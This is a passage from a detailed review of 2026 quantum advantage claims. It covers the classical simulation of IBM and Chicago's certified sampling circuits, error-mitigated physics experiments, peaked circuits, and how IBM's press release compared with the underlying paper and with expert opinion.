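The team also certified the fidelity of the classical strings. The sampler chooses the first 44 bits uniformly at random, which is nearly but not exactly correct. Before the run, the team picked 64 of the 1,389 draws to recompute at higher precision. These audits gave a fidelity of at least 0.908 with 95% confidence, compared with the hardware's 0.349. With only 64 audits, even a perfect sampler could not have been certified above 0.911.

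The certificate assumes that the higher-precision calculation is correct and that the computer's random numbers behave like real coin tosses. These assumptions are much milder than the quantum certificate's assumptions about hardware noise.

### Compressing the quantum state

The IBM and Chicago team had considered several other methods, and the obstacles it found to most of them still stand.

One method, also tested on the first circuit, stores the state as a row of linked arrays called a matrix product state (MPS). At each point in the row, the state is a sum of terms, each pairing a state of the left side with a state of the right side. The weights of these terms are called singular values. If a few terms have most of the weight, the program can drop the rest and lose little accuracy.

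In a highly entangled Clifford state, all the weights are equal. If there are $2^S$ terms and the program keeps only $\chi$ of them, the fidelity can be at most

$$F \le \frac{\chi}{2^S}.$$

When the 64 qubits are divided evenly, $S$ can reach 32. Matching a fidelity of 0.38 would then require 1.6 billion terms, and a single array in the middle of the row would take up about 43 million terabytes.

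T gates make the weights less equal, which could make simulation easier. But the team found that the weights still fell off slowly in circuits of 14 qubits and 14 layers with open ends. It also ran MPS simulations of the revised circuit on an H100. The running time grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each layer, and the circuit was harder to compress than a similar ring with random single-qubit gates. The amount of computation needed for all 73 layers is extrapolated from this measured exponential growth.

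### Splitting up the T gates

Stabilizer decomposition, by contrast, needs almost no extra computation to handle entanglement but a lot to handle T gates. It writes the effect of the T gates as a sum of Clifford terms, each easy to simulate. Treating six T gates one by one would give 64 terms, but better decompositions need only seven.

The team's fastest program, QuiZX, also simplifies the circuit as it goes. The team timed it on versions of the revised circuit with up to 70 T gates, and fitted the results with

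$$2.07 \times 10^{-5} \times 2^{0.327t}$$

for $t$ T gates. If this is in seconds, 314 T gates would take about $5 \times 10^{18}$ years.

The formula does not agree well with another of the team's measurements. It predicts 500 seconds for 75 T gates, but the XEB test of the revised circuit with 75 T gates took an average of 54,041 seconds per string, 108 times as long. If the formula were in minutes, it would be too low by a factor of only about two. The choice of which 75 gates to include could also affect the time.

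A factor of 100 hardly matters next to the uncertainty in the exponent. The team also tried 0.228, the lowest exponent that theorists conjecture is possible for this type of method. With the same starting factor, the estimate for 314 T gates drops from $5 \times 10^{18}$ years to about two billion years. Both runtimes are impractical, but they differ by a factor of two billion, so neither estimate is much use as a prediction.

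Those times are for computing one probability. The usual way to sample from the probabilities chooses one bit at a time, and each step can require an amplitude from a circuit with twice as many T gates. *Classical Clifford+T Sampling without Computing Marginals* (2026) gives an exact method that avoids this doubling and needs only $2t$ amplitudes per sample, where $t$ is the number of T gates. The revised circuit has 314 T gates, so it would need 628 amplitudes, but each would still take far too much computation if the program had to decompose all 314 gates.

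### Hybrids, noise and approximate circuits

Hybrid methods handle the Clifford gates separately and use an MPS only for what the T gates add. When a new T gate is independent of the earlier ones, the program can rearrange the Clifford part so that the gate acts on a single untouched qubit and creates no entanglement. A 64-qubit circuit can have at most 64 such gates, and the first 64 T gates in the revised circuit are all of this kind.

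The other 250 create entanglement. In the team's tests, the number of MPS terms then grew by a factor of about $2^{0.19}$, or 14%, with each T gate. If that rate held, the MPS would reach its maximum of $2^{32}$ terms after about 230 T gates. A related program, Clifft, stores amplitudes directly and would have to store $2^{64}$ of them.

Other algorithms take advantage of noise, and some run in polynomial time, but the exponent rises quickly as the error rate falls. To match a fidelity of 0.38 over about 2,500 gates, a simulator could allow an error rate of only 0.039% per gate, whereas published tests of the method the team tried go no lower than 6%. When the team ran it on the revised circuit with a limit of 256 terms, it hit the limit after four of the 73 layers. This result is good evidence against this particular program but weaker evidence against noise-based methods in general.

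Finally, a classical program could simulate a simpler circuit in place of the real one. Each replacement of a T gate with an S gate, which is Clifford, keeps about 85% of the fidelity. These losses multiply, so the team estimated that a program could replace only about five T gates before the fidelity fell below 0.38. Clifford approximations to groups of T gates might raise this to 12, which would still leave 302 T gates. The team tested the S-gate replacements on slices of 12 and 14 qubits, and the fidelity fell at the same rate in both, so the result probably carries over to 64 qubits.

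### What the estimates missed

The team mostly treated entanglement and T gates as separate obstacles to simulation. It found a lot of both, but most of the entanglement in the revised circuit comes early and most of the T gates come late. For a method that can use this timing, the circuit is much easier to simulate than would be expected from the totals alone.

The team's stabilizer entropy test on 20-qubit circuits did not reveal this, because stabilizer entropy describes only the final state, not how much work it takes to reach it.

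The hybrid methods came closer to revealing the problem. The team found that 64 T gates were free by calculating how many of the 314 were independent. Qiu and colleagues did essentially the same calculation for the first half of the circuit alone and got 1.

The team also repeated its search of 100 million random divisions on the revised circuit. The lowest rank it found between two groups in the Clifford state's graph was 27, which implies at least $2^{27}$ operations, again a trivial number. Random sampling could also easily miss a better division, and the team acknowledged this by calling the result an upper bound.

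The minimum rank of 27 seems to reflect how many divisions the team tried, and may not reflect anything specific about this circuit. In a completely random graph, a search of 100 million even divisions would find about ten with rank 27, but only about one such search in 200 would find a rank of 26. The same reasoning predicts a minimum of 30 for 70 qubits, which is what the team found for the first circuit.

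High entanglement can even make sampling easier. In April 2026, IBM posted an earlier 70-qubit circuit with no T gates inside it, whose hardness came from rotating each qubit before measurement. The experimenters estimated that classical simulation would take up to $10^{25}$ seconds. Qiu and colleagues found a way to divide the qubits into halves with the maximum possible entanglement between them, so the bits from one half are uniformly random. Their program picks those 35 bits at random and then calculates the $2^{35}$ amplitudes of the other half. It produced 1,726 strings in 1,265 seconds, compared with 1,950 on the quantum computer.

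Manabe and colleagues concluded more cautiously in October that the revised circuit was beyond the exact tensor network methods they had considered. That remains true, although Renaud had already posted the probabilities by then. Three circuits from this family have now turned out to be much easier to simulate than their designers estimated, and each time the successful method used structure that the designers had ignored. Estimating that a given set of methods would fail is therefore weak evidence that the next method will fail too, especially when the circuit is only a few weeks old.

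### Choosing a harder circuit

A designer can make the sweep harder mainly by adding layers, changing the gates or closing the chain into a ring. Manabe and colleagues estimated the maximum number of layers at which 1,024 H100s could compute one amplitude of a large circuit in a day. The limit is 86 layers for an open chain with CZ gates, about 53 for a ring, and 44 for an open chain with general two-qubit gates.

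The open chain reaches an abrupt limit at 87 layers, where the largest array no longer fits in memory. Splitting up the calculation raises the time for even a 44-qubit circuit to about two years. But extra layers also add more gates and more errors.

Most general two-qubit gates are incompatible with the error checks. Some Clifford gates would have the same effect on the sweep, but each might require several of the hardware's native gates. Closing the chain adds the least overhead of the three changes, provided the chip has a suitable loop of qubits.

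These changes are not enough against Renaud's method, which a designer can block only with enough independent T gates early in the circuit. More layers can make that harder to achieve. Qiu and colleagues generated random circuits with IBM's public software for adding checks, and counted the places in the first half of each circuit where a T gate could go. The averages for 64 qubits and 16 checks were:

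| Layers | Early places open to T gates | Independent early T gates |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 64 |
| 64 | 6% | 62 |
| 96 | 0% | 0 |

The checks do not reach back to the first half of the shallow circuits, but they cover it completely in the deepest ones. The most promising circuits are about as deep as they are wide. They have only a few allowed places left, but almost all of the possible independent directions are still available. The revised circuit, with 73 layers on 64 qubits, was slightly too deep. The first circuit had 91 allowed places in its first 35 layers, but they were irrelevant because its end was open.

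On 10 November, the IBM and Chicago team posted its third circuit, which has 34 independent T gates in the first half instead of one. The best order that Qiu and colleagues found for it has width 61, so the table would fill about 18 million terabytes. The third circuit's certified fidelity is lower than the revised circuit's, but that doesn't prove that early T gates must lower certified fidelity. Qiu and colleagues constructed circuits with any number of compatible T gates and no loss of certified fidelity, although those circuits aren't known to be hard to simulate.

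They suggest combining their method with a stabilizer decomposition of only the early T gates. The decomposition uses seven terms for every six T gates, so the third circuit's 35 early T gates would give at most $7^6$, or about 118,000, terms. If each term took as long to simulate as the revised circuit, one sample would take about a week on a single H200, or ten minutes on 1,024 of them. This is a rough guess, because T gates in the middle layers could make each term much harder to simulate. But it puts the third circuit close to the reach of known techniques, so a few weeks without a successful simulation is not strong evidence that the circuit is hard to simulate.

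## Other ways of earning trust in a quantum result

Classical simulations have overturned the hardness claims for IBM and Chicago's first and revised circuits, but the scores they produced were consistent with the fidelity certificates. Other teams have tried to establish accuracy without a certificate. Some compare several methods or machines, some plant an answer that anyone can check, and some still rely on statistical scores.

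Many of these attempts are on the public website where IBM and Chicago posted their circuits. The Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* pages have three categories:

- For observable estimation, teams submit the average of some measured quantity, which should have a provable error bar.
- For variational problems, they submit an energy that cannot be lower than the true minimum.
- For classically verifiable problems, they submit an answer that others can check efficiently.

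Answers in the second category can be ranked even if nobody knows the exact value. Every possible state of a molecule has at least the molecule's minimum energy, so the lowest valid entry is the closest to the truth. For one cluster of iron and sulfur atoms, the Quantum Advantage Tracker lists energies of −326.547 and −326.742 hartrees from two classical methods, and the second is better because it is lower. A quantum computer could beat both with a still lower estimate, provided that noise had not pushed that estimate below the true minimum.

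### Removing noise from an average

IBM and Chicago's certificate applies to a whole quantum state. Physicists often need only one average, such as how strongly a material is magnetized, and they can use error mitigation to correct that average for noise without repairing the state.

One version, probabilistic error cancellation (PEC), undoes the noise on average. Suppose that a qubit flips by mistake in 10% of runs, so that an average of 1 falls to 0.8. The experimenter deliberately flips the qubit in a random 10% of runs, reverses the sign of those results, and multiplies the overall average by 1.25, which brings it back to 1. The extra flips are needed because multiplying by 1.25 alone would correct this average but distort any quantity that the error had not changed. The full procedure corrects every quantity, even if more gates follow.

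PEC requires an accurate model of the noise and many runs. Multiplying by 1.25 also magnifies the statistical scatter, so the experimenter needs about 1.6 times as many runs for the same precision. Ten such errors require 87 times as many.

Zero-noise extrapolation requires fewer resources. The experimenter measures the average at several noise levels and fits a curve to estimate what it would be with no noise. The accuracy of the estimate depends on choosing the right curve. For example, if the average is 0.4 at the normal noise level and 0.2 at twice that level, a straight line gives 0.6 at zero noise and an exponential curve gives 0.8.

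Leviatan, Watad and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation*. The team came from Qedma, an Israeli company that makes error-mitigation software, along with IBM, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the company BlueQubit. They simulated a magnet driven by regular pulses. In each cycle, the machine rotated all the qubits and made neighbouring ones interact.

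In exact simulations of 21, 28 and 35 qubits, the magnetization settled down but, surprisingly, kept a small oscillation that repeated about every four cycles. The oscillation was weaker in larger systems, but three sizes were too few to tell whether it would eventually disappear. The team therefore ran systems of 51 and 74 qubits on IBM Boston.

The evidence for the 51-qubit results gets weaker as the cycles go on:

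| Cycles | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Up to about 11 | PEC agrees with reliable classical simulations |
| About 12 to 16 | PEC agrees with extrapolation, but classical methods begin to fail |
| 17 to 30 | Extrapolation only, because PEC would take too many runs |

The team also repeated selected cycles on two of Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines, using a simpler kind of extrapolation. The results agreed within their statistical uncertainty. Trapped ions and superconducting circuits have different noise, so an error specific to IBM's chip would probably have caused a disagreement. But both results relied on extrapolation, and the comparison covered only some of the cycles.

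A curve fitted to all five system sizes levels off at an oscillation amplitude of 0.0096, with a 68% interval from 0.0081 to 0.011. When only the three small systems were used, the interval included zero. Leviatan and colleagues conclude that the oscillation probably persists in very large systems of the same ladder-like shape. This conclusion depends on the type of curve fitted, and the interval doesn't account for possible bias from the extrapolation to zero noise. A bias that changed every average by the same percentage would alter the size of the oscillation but could not create one.

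### One measurement under five kinds of noise

IBM and Algorithmiq, a quantum software company based in Milan, tested their result by changing the noise. In *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification*, Barron, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) measured an operator Loschmidt echo, which shows how the influence of one part of a quantum system spreads to other parts. They used 56 qubits and chose an observable $O$ that multiplies the Z results of 12 of them. The experiment has four steps:

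1. The machine prepares a state in which $O$ has a known value and runs a circuit.
2. It rotates some of the qubits by an angle $\delta$.
3. It runs the circuit in reverse.
4. It measures $O$ and compares the result with the starting value.

Without the rotation, the circuit and its reverse cancel, so $O$ returns to its starting value and the echo is exactly 1. With the rotation, the echo depends on how much the circuit has spread the influence of $O$ to the rotated qubits. Averaged over starting states, it is

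$$S_\delta = \frac{1}{2^n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(O_U\, V_\delta^\dagger\, O_U\, V_\delta\right),$$

where $O_U$ is the observable after the circuit has spread it, $V_\delta$ is the set of rotations, and the trace divided by $2^n$ does the averaging.

Noise makes the echo smaller, but its correct value at $\delta = 0$ is known to be 1. If the machine measures 0.5 there and 0.3 with the rotation, the team estimates the echo as 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This correction, called global rescaling, assumes that noise shrinks both measurements by the same factor.

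The team tested this assumption on its deepest circuit, which had 1,488 two-qubit gates. It ran the circuit on IBM Boston at two gate speeds, on a second processor, IBM Pittsburgh, and with two kinds of deliberately added noise. The raw echoes differed by up to a factor of two, but after rescaling, all five were within 0.03 of one another.

A bias that all five settings share could still go unnoticed. Suppose the true echo is 0.6, but every setting gives a rotated measurement 10% higher than the assumption predicts. One setting might give 0.5 without the rotation and 0.33 with it, and a noisier one 0.25 and 0.165. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.66 in both cases. A bias caused by noise would probably change when the noise changed this much, so the test is much better than repeating the experiment on the same machine. However, on shallower circuits with known answers, the rescaled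 values were slightly too high.

The team also used PEC, which provides error bounds, but only on the shallower circuits, where the results agreed with classical simulations within those bounds. Barron and colleagues estimate that modestly lower hardware error rates would make PEC practical for the deepest circuit. Until then, the error bars on the hardest results cover only statistical scatter. By contrast, the certificate for IBM and Chicago's sampling circuits gives a lower bound for the hard circuit itself, if its assumptions hold.

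### What the classical methods predicted

Both teams compared their results with two main kinds of classical simulation. One stores the quantum state as a network of linked arrays. It combines the arrays quickly using belief propagation, which is only approximate when the network contains loops. The other, Pauli propagation, starts from the measured observable and works backwards through the circuit. The observable becomes a growing sum of Pauli products, and the program has to drop or sample some of them to save memory.

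For Qedma's 51-qubit magnet, the team ran the array method at two sizes. The two runs agreed for about 12 cycles and then diverged. The magnetization in the larger run began to rise, and by about cycle 16 it had passed the level where theory predicted it would settle. The team regards this as a numerical error.

Pauli propagation failed earlier. RIKEN's supercomputer Fugaku kept about a trillion Pauli products on 12,888 of its nodes, but runs that used different rules for dropping products gave different results after about seven cycles. Around cycle 15, both runs predicted a peak where the quantum computer had measured a trough. To find out why, the team simulated 21 qubits, which have only about 4.4 trillion possible products. The program reproduced the oscillation only if it kept 10–20% of them. Keeping enough for 51 qubits would mean storing around $10^{30}$ products.

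In the Algorithmiq experiment, the two classical methods failed in opposite conditions. The team could adjust how nearly two halves of the circuit cancelled. When they almost cancelled, the array method's result agreed with the quantum computer's. When they were far from cancelling, the array method did not converge, and a version of Pauli propagation that used random sampling came closer to the quantum result. In between, the two classical methods and the quantum computer all gave different results.

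Earlier versions of the echo experiment on the Quantum Advantage Tracker show how this disagreement grows with circuit size. The table gives the estimated echo for three circuits:

| Method | 49 qubits, 648 gates | 49 qubits, 1,296 gates | 70 qubits, 1,872 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computer, rescaled | 0.824 | 0.649 to 0.662 | 0.673 |
| Random sampling on a laptop | 0.808 | 0.619 | 0.614 |
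| Linked arrays | 0.822 | 0.882 | 0.874 |

The methods nearly agree on the smallest circuit. On the largest, the laptop took 1,890 seconds and the quantum computer took 4,410, but their answers differed by 0.059. The entries don't show which answer is closer to the truth, because none includes the provable error bar that this category is supposed to require.

### Why disagreement does not prove the quantum answer

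When classical methods give different values for the same echo, at most one of them is correct. Their disagreement doesn't show that the quantum computer is right, because it is also an approximate method with its own errors.

The disagreement does support the other half of an advantage claim, because it suggests that the tested classical methods cannot produce a reliable estimate. Evidence that the quantum computer can produce one must come from tests of the quantum computer itself. For Qedma, these are mainly the early cycles and the comparisons across mitigation methods and machines. For Algorithmiq, they are the tests on shallow circuits and the changes in noise. Barron and colleagues call their quantum estimate the most credible of the methods they considered. That seems fair, but it could still be wrong by more than its error bar.

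Researchers should also not reject a classical method just because it disagrees with the quantum result. Leviatan and colleagues tried a one-dimensional array method with a correction fitted to smaller systems, and some of its 51-qubit curves resembled the quantum data. They rejected it partly because its oscillation did not shrink steadily with system size, whereas the oscillation in the exact simulations and the quantum data did. Using the comparison with the quantum data as evidence that those data are right would be circular. The curves also kept changing as the arrays got larger, which gave the team an independent reason to reject the method.

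Since July 2026, nobody appears to have published a classical simulation that reproduces the hardest part of either experiment. IBM (2026) wrote in its press release with Algorithmiq that no classical method had worked reliably across the full range in the problem's eight months on the tracker. But the exact circuits changed during that time, and researchers have had much less time to try simulating the late Qedma cycles and the 56-qubit echo classically than they have had with Google's circuits.

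Other claims about simulating physics have faced quick replies. One experiment on an IBM processor simulated electrons hopping along a chain in 166 seconds, not counting some of the error correction in post-processing. In August, *Fast classical simulation of ‘Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models’* (2026) described a classical method that computed one of the measured quantities in 51 seconds on a single graphics processor. With up to 120 graphics processors, the method could compute all 7,260 quantities in less than 166 seconds.

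A classical calculation made in response to a quantum experiment can support the quantum answer while weakening the claim of advantage, as happened with IBM's sampling circuits. *QSim-Arena* (Xu, Wang and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a magnet simulated on 56 trapped ions. Another group later used an array method with a correction similar to the one Qedma's team tried, and its results agreed with the measurements within the estimated errors.

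### Planting an answer in the circuit

A sampling task is much easier to check if one output string is far more likely than the others and the circuit's designer knows which one it is. Scott Aaronson and Yuxuan Zhang proposed such circuits, called peaked circuits, in 2024. Finding the string from the circuit's description should be hard, but anyone who learns the answer can compare it with the machine's output. On 56 qubits, a random guess would be right once in $7 \times 10^{16}$ tries, so a correct string is almost certainly not luck.

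Aaronson and Zhang's method worked only for circuits small enough to simulate. In *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (2025), Hrant Gharibyan and colleagues at BlueQubit made larger ones:

1. They trained a shallow circuit to give one string a probability of about 10%.
2. They inserted a deep circuit followed by its reverse. Together these do nothing to the output, but they add many gates.
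3. They disguised the cancellation by changing gates and swapping qubits.

Gharibyan and colleagues' largest circuit had 56 qubits and 1,917 two-qubit gates. A Quantinuum machine found the string in less than two hours. According to *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, IBM's blog post about these experiments, BlueQubit estimated that its classical method would take 3.2 million years. Gharibyan and colleagues did not claim that classical simulation was impossible.

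In *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* (April 2026), Kremer and Dupuis of IBM found the string in 4,059 seconds on one graphics processor. Their program starts in the middle of the circuit, where the deep part meets its reverse, and combines gates from both sides. In an undisguised circuit these gates would cancel, so the arrays would stay small. BlueQubit had already tested this attack and found that the hidden swaps made the arrays grow too large to handle.

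Kremer and Dupuis added a way to find the swaps. When the arrays get too large, the program tries swapping neighbouring qubits and keeps the swaps that shrink the arrays. It then relabels the qubits in the rest of the circuit and continues. The planted string appeared about 110 times in 1,000 classical samples, close to the designed probability of 10%.

The lead changed several times between quantum and classical methods on IBM's own hardware. In November 2025, IBM and BlueQubit ran peaked circuits with about 4,000 two-qubit gates on IBM Boston, and the quantum computer beat BlueQubit's classical method. Within days, IBM researchers had a faster classical method. In December, better calibration let the quantum computer run circuits with 5,000 gates in under 12 minutes, while BlueQubit's methods would have taken an estimated four months. By February, new classical methods had overtaken the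 quantum computers again.

For a 49-qubit circuit from this exchange, the Quantum Advantage Tracker listed these times in May 2026:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| IBM Boston, plus classical processing | 633 + 197 seconds |
| BlueQubit's classical method, one H100 | 2,400 seconds |
| IBM's classical method, one H100 | 38 seconds |

All three methods found the right string. The quantum method was about three times as fast as BlueQubit's classical method, but 22 times slower than IBM's.

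A planted string is stronger evidence of a correct answer than agreement between machines, because it requires no assumptions about noise. But the people running the machine must not know the string in advance, and a correct string doesn't show that the machine got the other probabilities right. The main weakness so far is in showing that the task is hard for a classical computer. A designer has to build in some structure to know the answer, and in these circuits a classical program could find and use that structure. IBM and Chicago's error checks had a similar effect by pushing most of the T gates towards the end of the revised circuit.

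### Random circuits on a cloud machine

BlueQubit has also run ordinary random circuit sampling on Nighthawk r2, an IBM processor with 120 qubits in a square grid. The team used IBM's standard cloud service, without tuning the chip for the experiment. It has reported two different runs, and the first is still the better known. ScienceAlert's article *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer* (Starr, 2026) describes the September version. The current paper, dated 1 December, uses a larger circuit:

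| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 61 | 78 |
| Cycles | 36 | 40 |
| Two-qubit gates | 918 | 1,330 |
| Time for a million strings | 19 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Estimated time on Frontier | About 110 years | At least 1,200 years |

The December estimate depends heavily on how much memory is available. A program that stored all $2^{78}$ amplitudes would take 1,200 years, but it would need around 100 million times as much memory as the Frontier supercomputer has. Of the methods Sedrakyan and colleagues considered, the fastest that fits in Frontier's memory would take about 290 million years. These estimates are for known methods, and better methods could reduce them, as they did for IBM and Chicago's circuits.

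Nobody can compute the XEB score of the full circuit, so the team estimated its fidelity from patch circuits, as Google had, and from circuits run forwards and then backwards, as Quantinuum had. The two estimates agreed at every depth tested from 20 to 40 cycles. At 40 cycles, the fitted fidelity was 0.00018, about 2,000 times lower than the certified minimum for IBM and Chicago's revised circuit.

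The fidelity is so low that the published strings could not confirm the result even if someone computed their ideal probabilities. With a million strings, the XEB score has a standard error of about 0.001, more than five times the expected score, so the test could not distinguish them from uniformly random strings. Detecting the expected score at three standard errors would take about 280 million strings, which the machine could produce in less than two hours.

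The team also tested whether a classical program could reach the same score by separating a few qubits from the rest. The versions of this attack that needed the least computation scored too close to zero to measure. The strongest version scored about 0.00011 at 40 cycles, compared with the quantum computer's estimated 0.00018. It would also require simulating the other 77 qubits exactly, which would take about 3,000 times as much computation as imitating the machine at its actual fidelity. At 36 cycles, the same version would have scored slightly higher than the quantum computer.

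The table compares these methods with IBM and Chicago's certificate.

| Case | What one has to trust | What the team checks | Simulated classically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Chicago, sampling with T gates | The operators, the assumptions about noise, and nearly noiseless T gates | Fidelity of the same circuit without T gates | First and revised circuits: yes. Third: not so far |
| Qedma, driven magnet | The noise model up to cycle 16 and the extrapolation after that | Early cycles against classical results, then agreement between methods and machines | Early cycles only |
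| Algorithmiq, echo | That noise shrinks the echo equally with and without the rotation | Shallow circuits against classical results, then five noise settings | Reliably only for the easier circuits |
| BlueQubit, peaked circuits | That the operators did not know the string in advance | The planted string | Yes, for the 56- and 49-qubit circuits |
| BlueQubit, random circuits | That the full circuit behaves like the simplified ones | Patches and reversed circuits | Not so far |

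## What the public claims said and how they were judged

IBM's press release announcing the first circuit quoted Jay Gambetta, a co-author of the paper, as saying, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era." Bill Fefferman, a University of Chicago computer scientist and another co-author, was more restrained. He said in the release that the experiment improves how researchers characterize the fidelity of hard quantum states, "increasing confidence that the quantum computer is solving a computationally hard problem."

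Gambetta also described the computation as "beyond the practical reach of classical computers", which the August simulation disproved for this circuit. Fefferman's statement has held up better because the simulation supported the fidelity estimate, although the problem was easier than Fefferman thought.

### The press release and the paper

The numbers in the release mostly match the first version of the paper, but IBM often left out the conditions attached to them.

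| Press release | First version of the paper | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations, 468 T gates | The same counts | Accurate, though "logical" here means error-detected |
| "Approximately 15 minutes" | 16.1 minutes of sampling, within an eight-hour experiment | Roughly right for the sampling alone |
| "New error correction method" | Error detection, with faulty runs discarded | Misleading |
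| Error rates 10 times lower than the physical rates | The same figure, for the runs that passed the checks | Accurate, but leaves out the discarded runs |
| Same hardness criteria as random circuit sampling (RCS) | Typical-case hardness of sampling depends on two unproven conjectures | Fair, but easy to misread |
| Many leading classical approaches had "prohibitive runtimes" | Many leading algorithms tested and judged intractable | Matches the paper, but the paper's estimate for tensor networks was too high |
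| A lower bound on fidelity "with statistical confidence" | At least 0.284 with 95% confidence, given assumptions about the device | Accurate, but leaves out the assumptions |
| Circuits and results openly released | Data and circuits available online | Accurate |

The two documents differ most importantly in how they describe how hard the task is for classical computers. Martiel and colleagues estimated that it was infeasible for "current tensor-network and stabilizer-based algorithms", and expected the simulation time to change as methods and hardware improved. Simulating one circuit does not defeat their stated main goal, which was to show that general hardness proofs and trustworthy execution can be combined on today's machines.

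In the release, IBM sometimes kept this qualification, as in "beyond the reach of leading classical simulation methods", and sometimes dropped it, as in "a classically intractable problem". Even the qualified claim was wrong, because tensor network contraction was already a leading method, and it worked once Manabe and colleagues put the steps in a better order.

IBM also wrote that it had been infeasible to verify hard RCS experiments "without making strong assumptions about the inner workings of the quantum computer". The new method still needs some assumptions, although IBM's wording could suggest otherwise. Martiel and colleagues claim only that these are "substantially weaker" than those behind earlier tests.

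Gambetta may have been more cautious elsewhere. Live in the Future's *IBM Lost $70 Billion in Market Value* (2026) quotes him as telling the financial magazine Barron's that "we're not claiming quantum advantage" and that "trusted computation" was the more nuanced term. The quotation is second-hand and hard to reconcile with a press release titled "IBM and The University of Chicago Demonstrate Quantum Advantage".

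IBM had already said publicly when it expected quantum advantage. In November 2025, a press release from Algorithmiq quoted Gambetta as saying that "rigorous scientific verification" would confirm it by the end of 2026. PostQuantum's *IBM's Quantum Advantage Claim* (2026) reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told investors that partners would demonstrate the first examples that year. These forecasts gave IBM a reason to present a promising result as conclusive.

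Live in the Future also notes that IBM's share price fell by 25% on 14 July, but doesn't claim that this prompted the announcement. The challenge had opened on the Quantum Advantage Tracker on 9 July, so the work was already under way.

### From speed to trust

The physicist John Preskill introduced the term "quantum supremacy" in 2012 for tasks that controlled quantum systems can do and ordinary digital computers cannot. People often judged such claims by comparing running times. IBM was sceptical of the Sycamore result that Google announced in 2019. According to PostQuantum, IBM proposed a different classical method and estimated that it would take two and a half days rather than 10,000 years.

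A comparison of running times says nothing about whether the quantum computer's output is right.

IBM now asks for evidence of accuracy as well. In its July blog post, IBM defined quantum advantage as a computation "beyond what classical computing can achieve alone" whose result can be rigorously validated. This follows a framework that Lanes and colleagues, from IBM and the French company Pasqal, published in 2025. As Live in the Future summarizes it, the framework has two conditions:

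- Someone can rigorously validate the quantum computer's output.
- The computation is more efficient, cheaper or more accurate than classical methods alone.

A fast machine with unverified answers would fail the first condition, so it is stricter than a test of speed alone. The second is looser than Preskill's idea, because a quantum computer could meet it on a task that classical computers can also do, if it did the task more cheaply.

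StorageReview's *IBM Quantum Advantage* welcomed the change, crediting the three July studies with moving the discussion "beyond runtime comparisons alone". But evidence of accuracy doesn't show an advantage if classical computers can do the same calculation. Gambetta made this point in an interview quoted in Ars Technica's *Quantum computers outperform classical ones, with results you can trust*: "Trusted computing when you can do classical simulations is irrelevant." By that standard, the first circuit's certificate stopped supporting a claim of advantage in August.

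### How the definition changes the verdict

Hangleiter gives three criteria for quantum advantage. The quantum computer has to solve a computational task specified in advance, and its lead over classical computers has to grow as the task gets larger. No classical computer of the time should be able to solve the actual task.

The first circuit meets the first criterion. The hardness proofs support the second, but they rely on unproven conjectures and do not account for the growing number of runs that error detection discards. The circuit fails the third criterion. The graphics processors that simulated it were already available in July, and Manabe and colleagues describe sweeping along a chain of qubits as a standard idea. Classical computers could therefore have simulated the circuit on the day IBM announced it, although nobody had shown this.

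The Quantum Advantage Tracker's definition of advantage depends on what classical computers are known to be able to do, so the first circuit could count as an advantage for about two weeks and then no longer qualify. A status that can change in this way suits a public challenge but is a weak basis for declaring an era of quantum advantage.

The definition also affects the verdict on the later circuits. The table shows where they stood in December 2026.

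| Test | First circuit | Revised circuit | Third circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the quantum computer faster? | Than eight graphics processors, yes; than 256, no (both projected) | About equal to eight graphics processors | No classical run to compare |
| Is the task beyond practical classical reach? | No | No | Not simulated so far |
| Is the result validated, and more efficient, cheaper or more accurate? | Validated under assumptions; the rest depends on which machines one compares | Validated under assumptions, but classical samples were more accurate and took about as long | Possibly, if one accepts the certificate |
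| Is the output useful? | No | No | No |

If the definition of quantum advantage includes usefulness, none of these circuits qualifies, however hard they are to simulate. Hangleiter doesn't require usefulness, and calls the task in the RCS experiments "(nearly) useless". In that view, an advantage experiment is meant to show that people can build and control machines with abilities that classical computers lack.

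In an analysis for PostQuantum, Marin Ivezic, a consultant who advises companies on quantum threats to encryption, found no reason in the July papers to revise estimates of when quantum computers will break codes. One 2025 design for a code-breaking machine needs about 1,400 logical qubits and billions of error-corrected operations. The experiment used far fewer operations, with 468 T gates in runs that the machine could discard.

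### What outside experts thought

Few independent experts seem to have commented publicly on this particular circuit. More have discussed whether quantum advantage exists, and their answers are relevant to Gambetta's talk of an "era" even when they don't apply to the experiment.

Hangleiter answered yes in March 2026, four months before the announcement. He compares the evidence from the RCS experiments to the evidence for the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, which physicists also accepted only after extensive modelling and data processing.

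Hangleiter takes several objections seriously. One is that noise rates will not keep falling as machines grow, so classical algorithms would eventually catch up. He replies that engineering, rather than any law of physics, currently limits the noise, and that error correction can take over later. A stronger objection, in his view, is that the theory of hardness is about nearly perfect sampling, while the experiments he discusses had fidelities of around 0.1%. He is still willing to bet "a pizza" that nobody will find an efficient classical algorithm for the experiments' actual task. IBM and Chicago's fidelity of around 30% makes this second objection less severe, though it is still far from nearly perfect.

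In the same essay, Hangleiter called for experiments on random circuits with symmetries, which experimenters can measure to check the state. The IBM and Chicago experiment was very similar, because the stabilizers of its Clifford circuit are symmetries. Hangleiter warned that such tests, like IBM's certificate, convince only people who trust the experimenter.

Hangleiter knows this experiment well but is not entirely independent of it. Martiel and colleagues thank him in their paper, and he wrote a 2025 paper on peaked circuits with three of them, Abhinav Deshpande, Fefferman and Soumik Ghosh.

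The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is a second prominent supporter of quantum advantage. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson (2026) called Qedma's magnet simulation a quantum advantage and wrote that, barring a breakthrough in complexity theory, "the reality of quantum advantage is no longer a live ...". He added that usefulness is still uncertain. He posted this on 7 August, a week before the simulation of IBM and Chicago's first circuit, and did not discuss that circuit.

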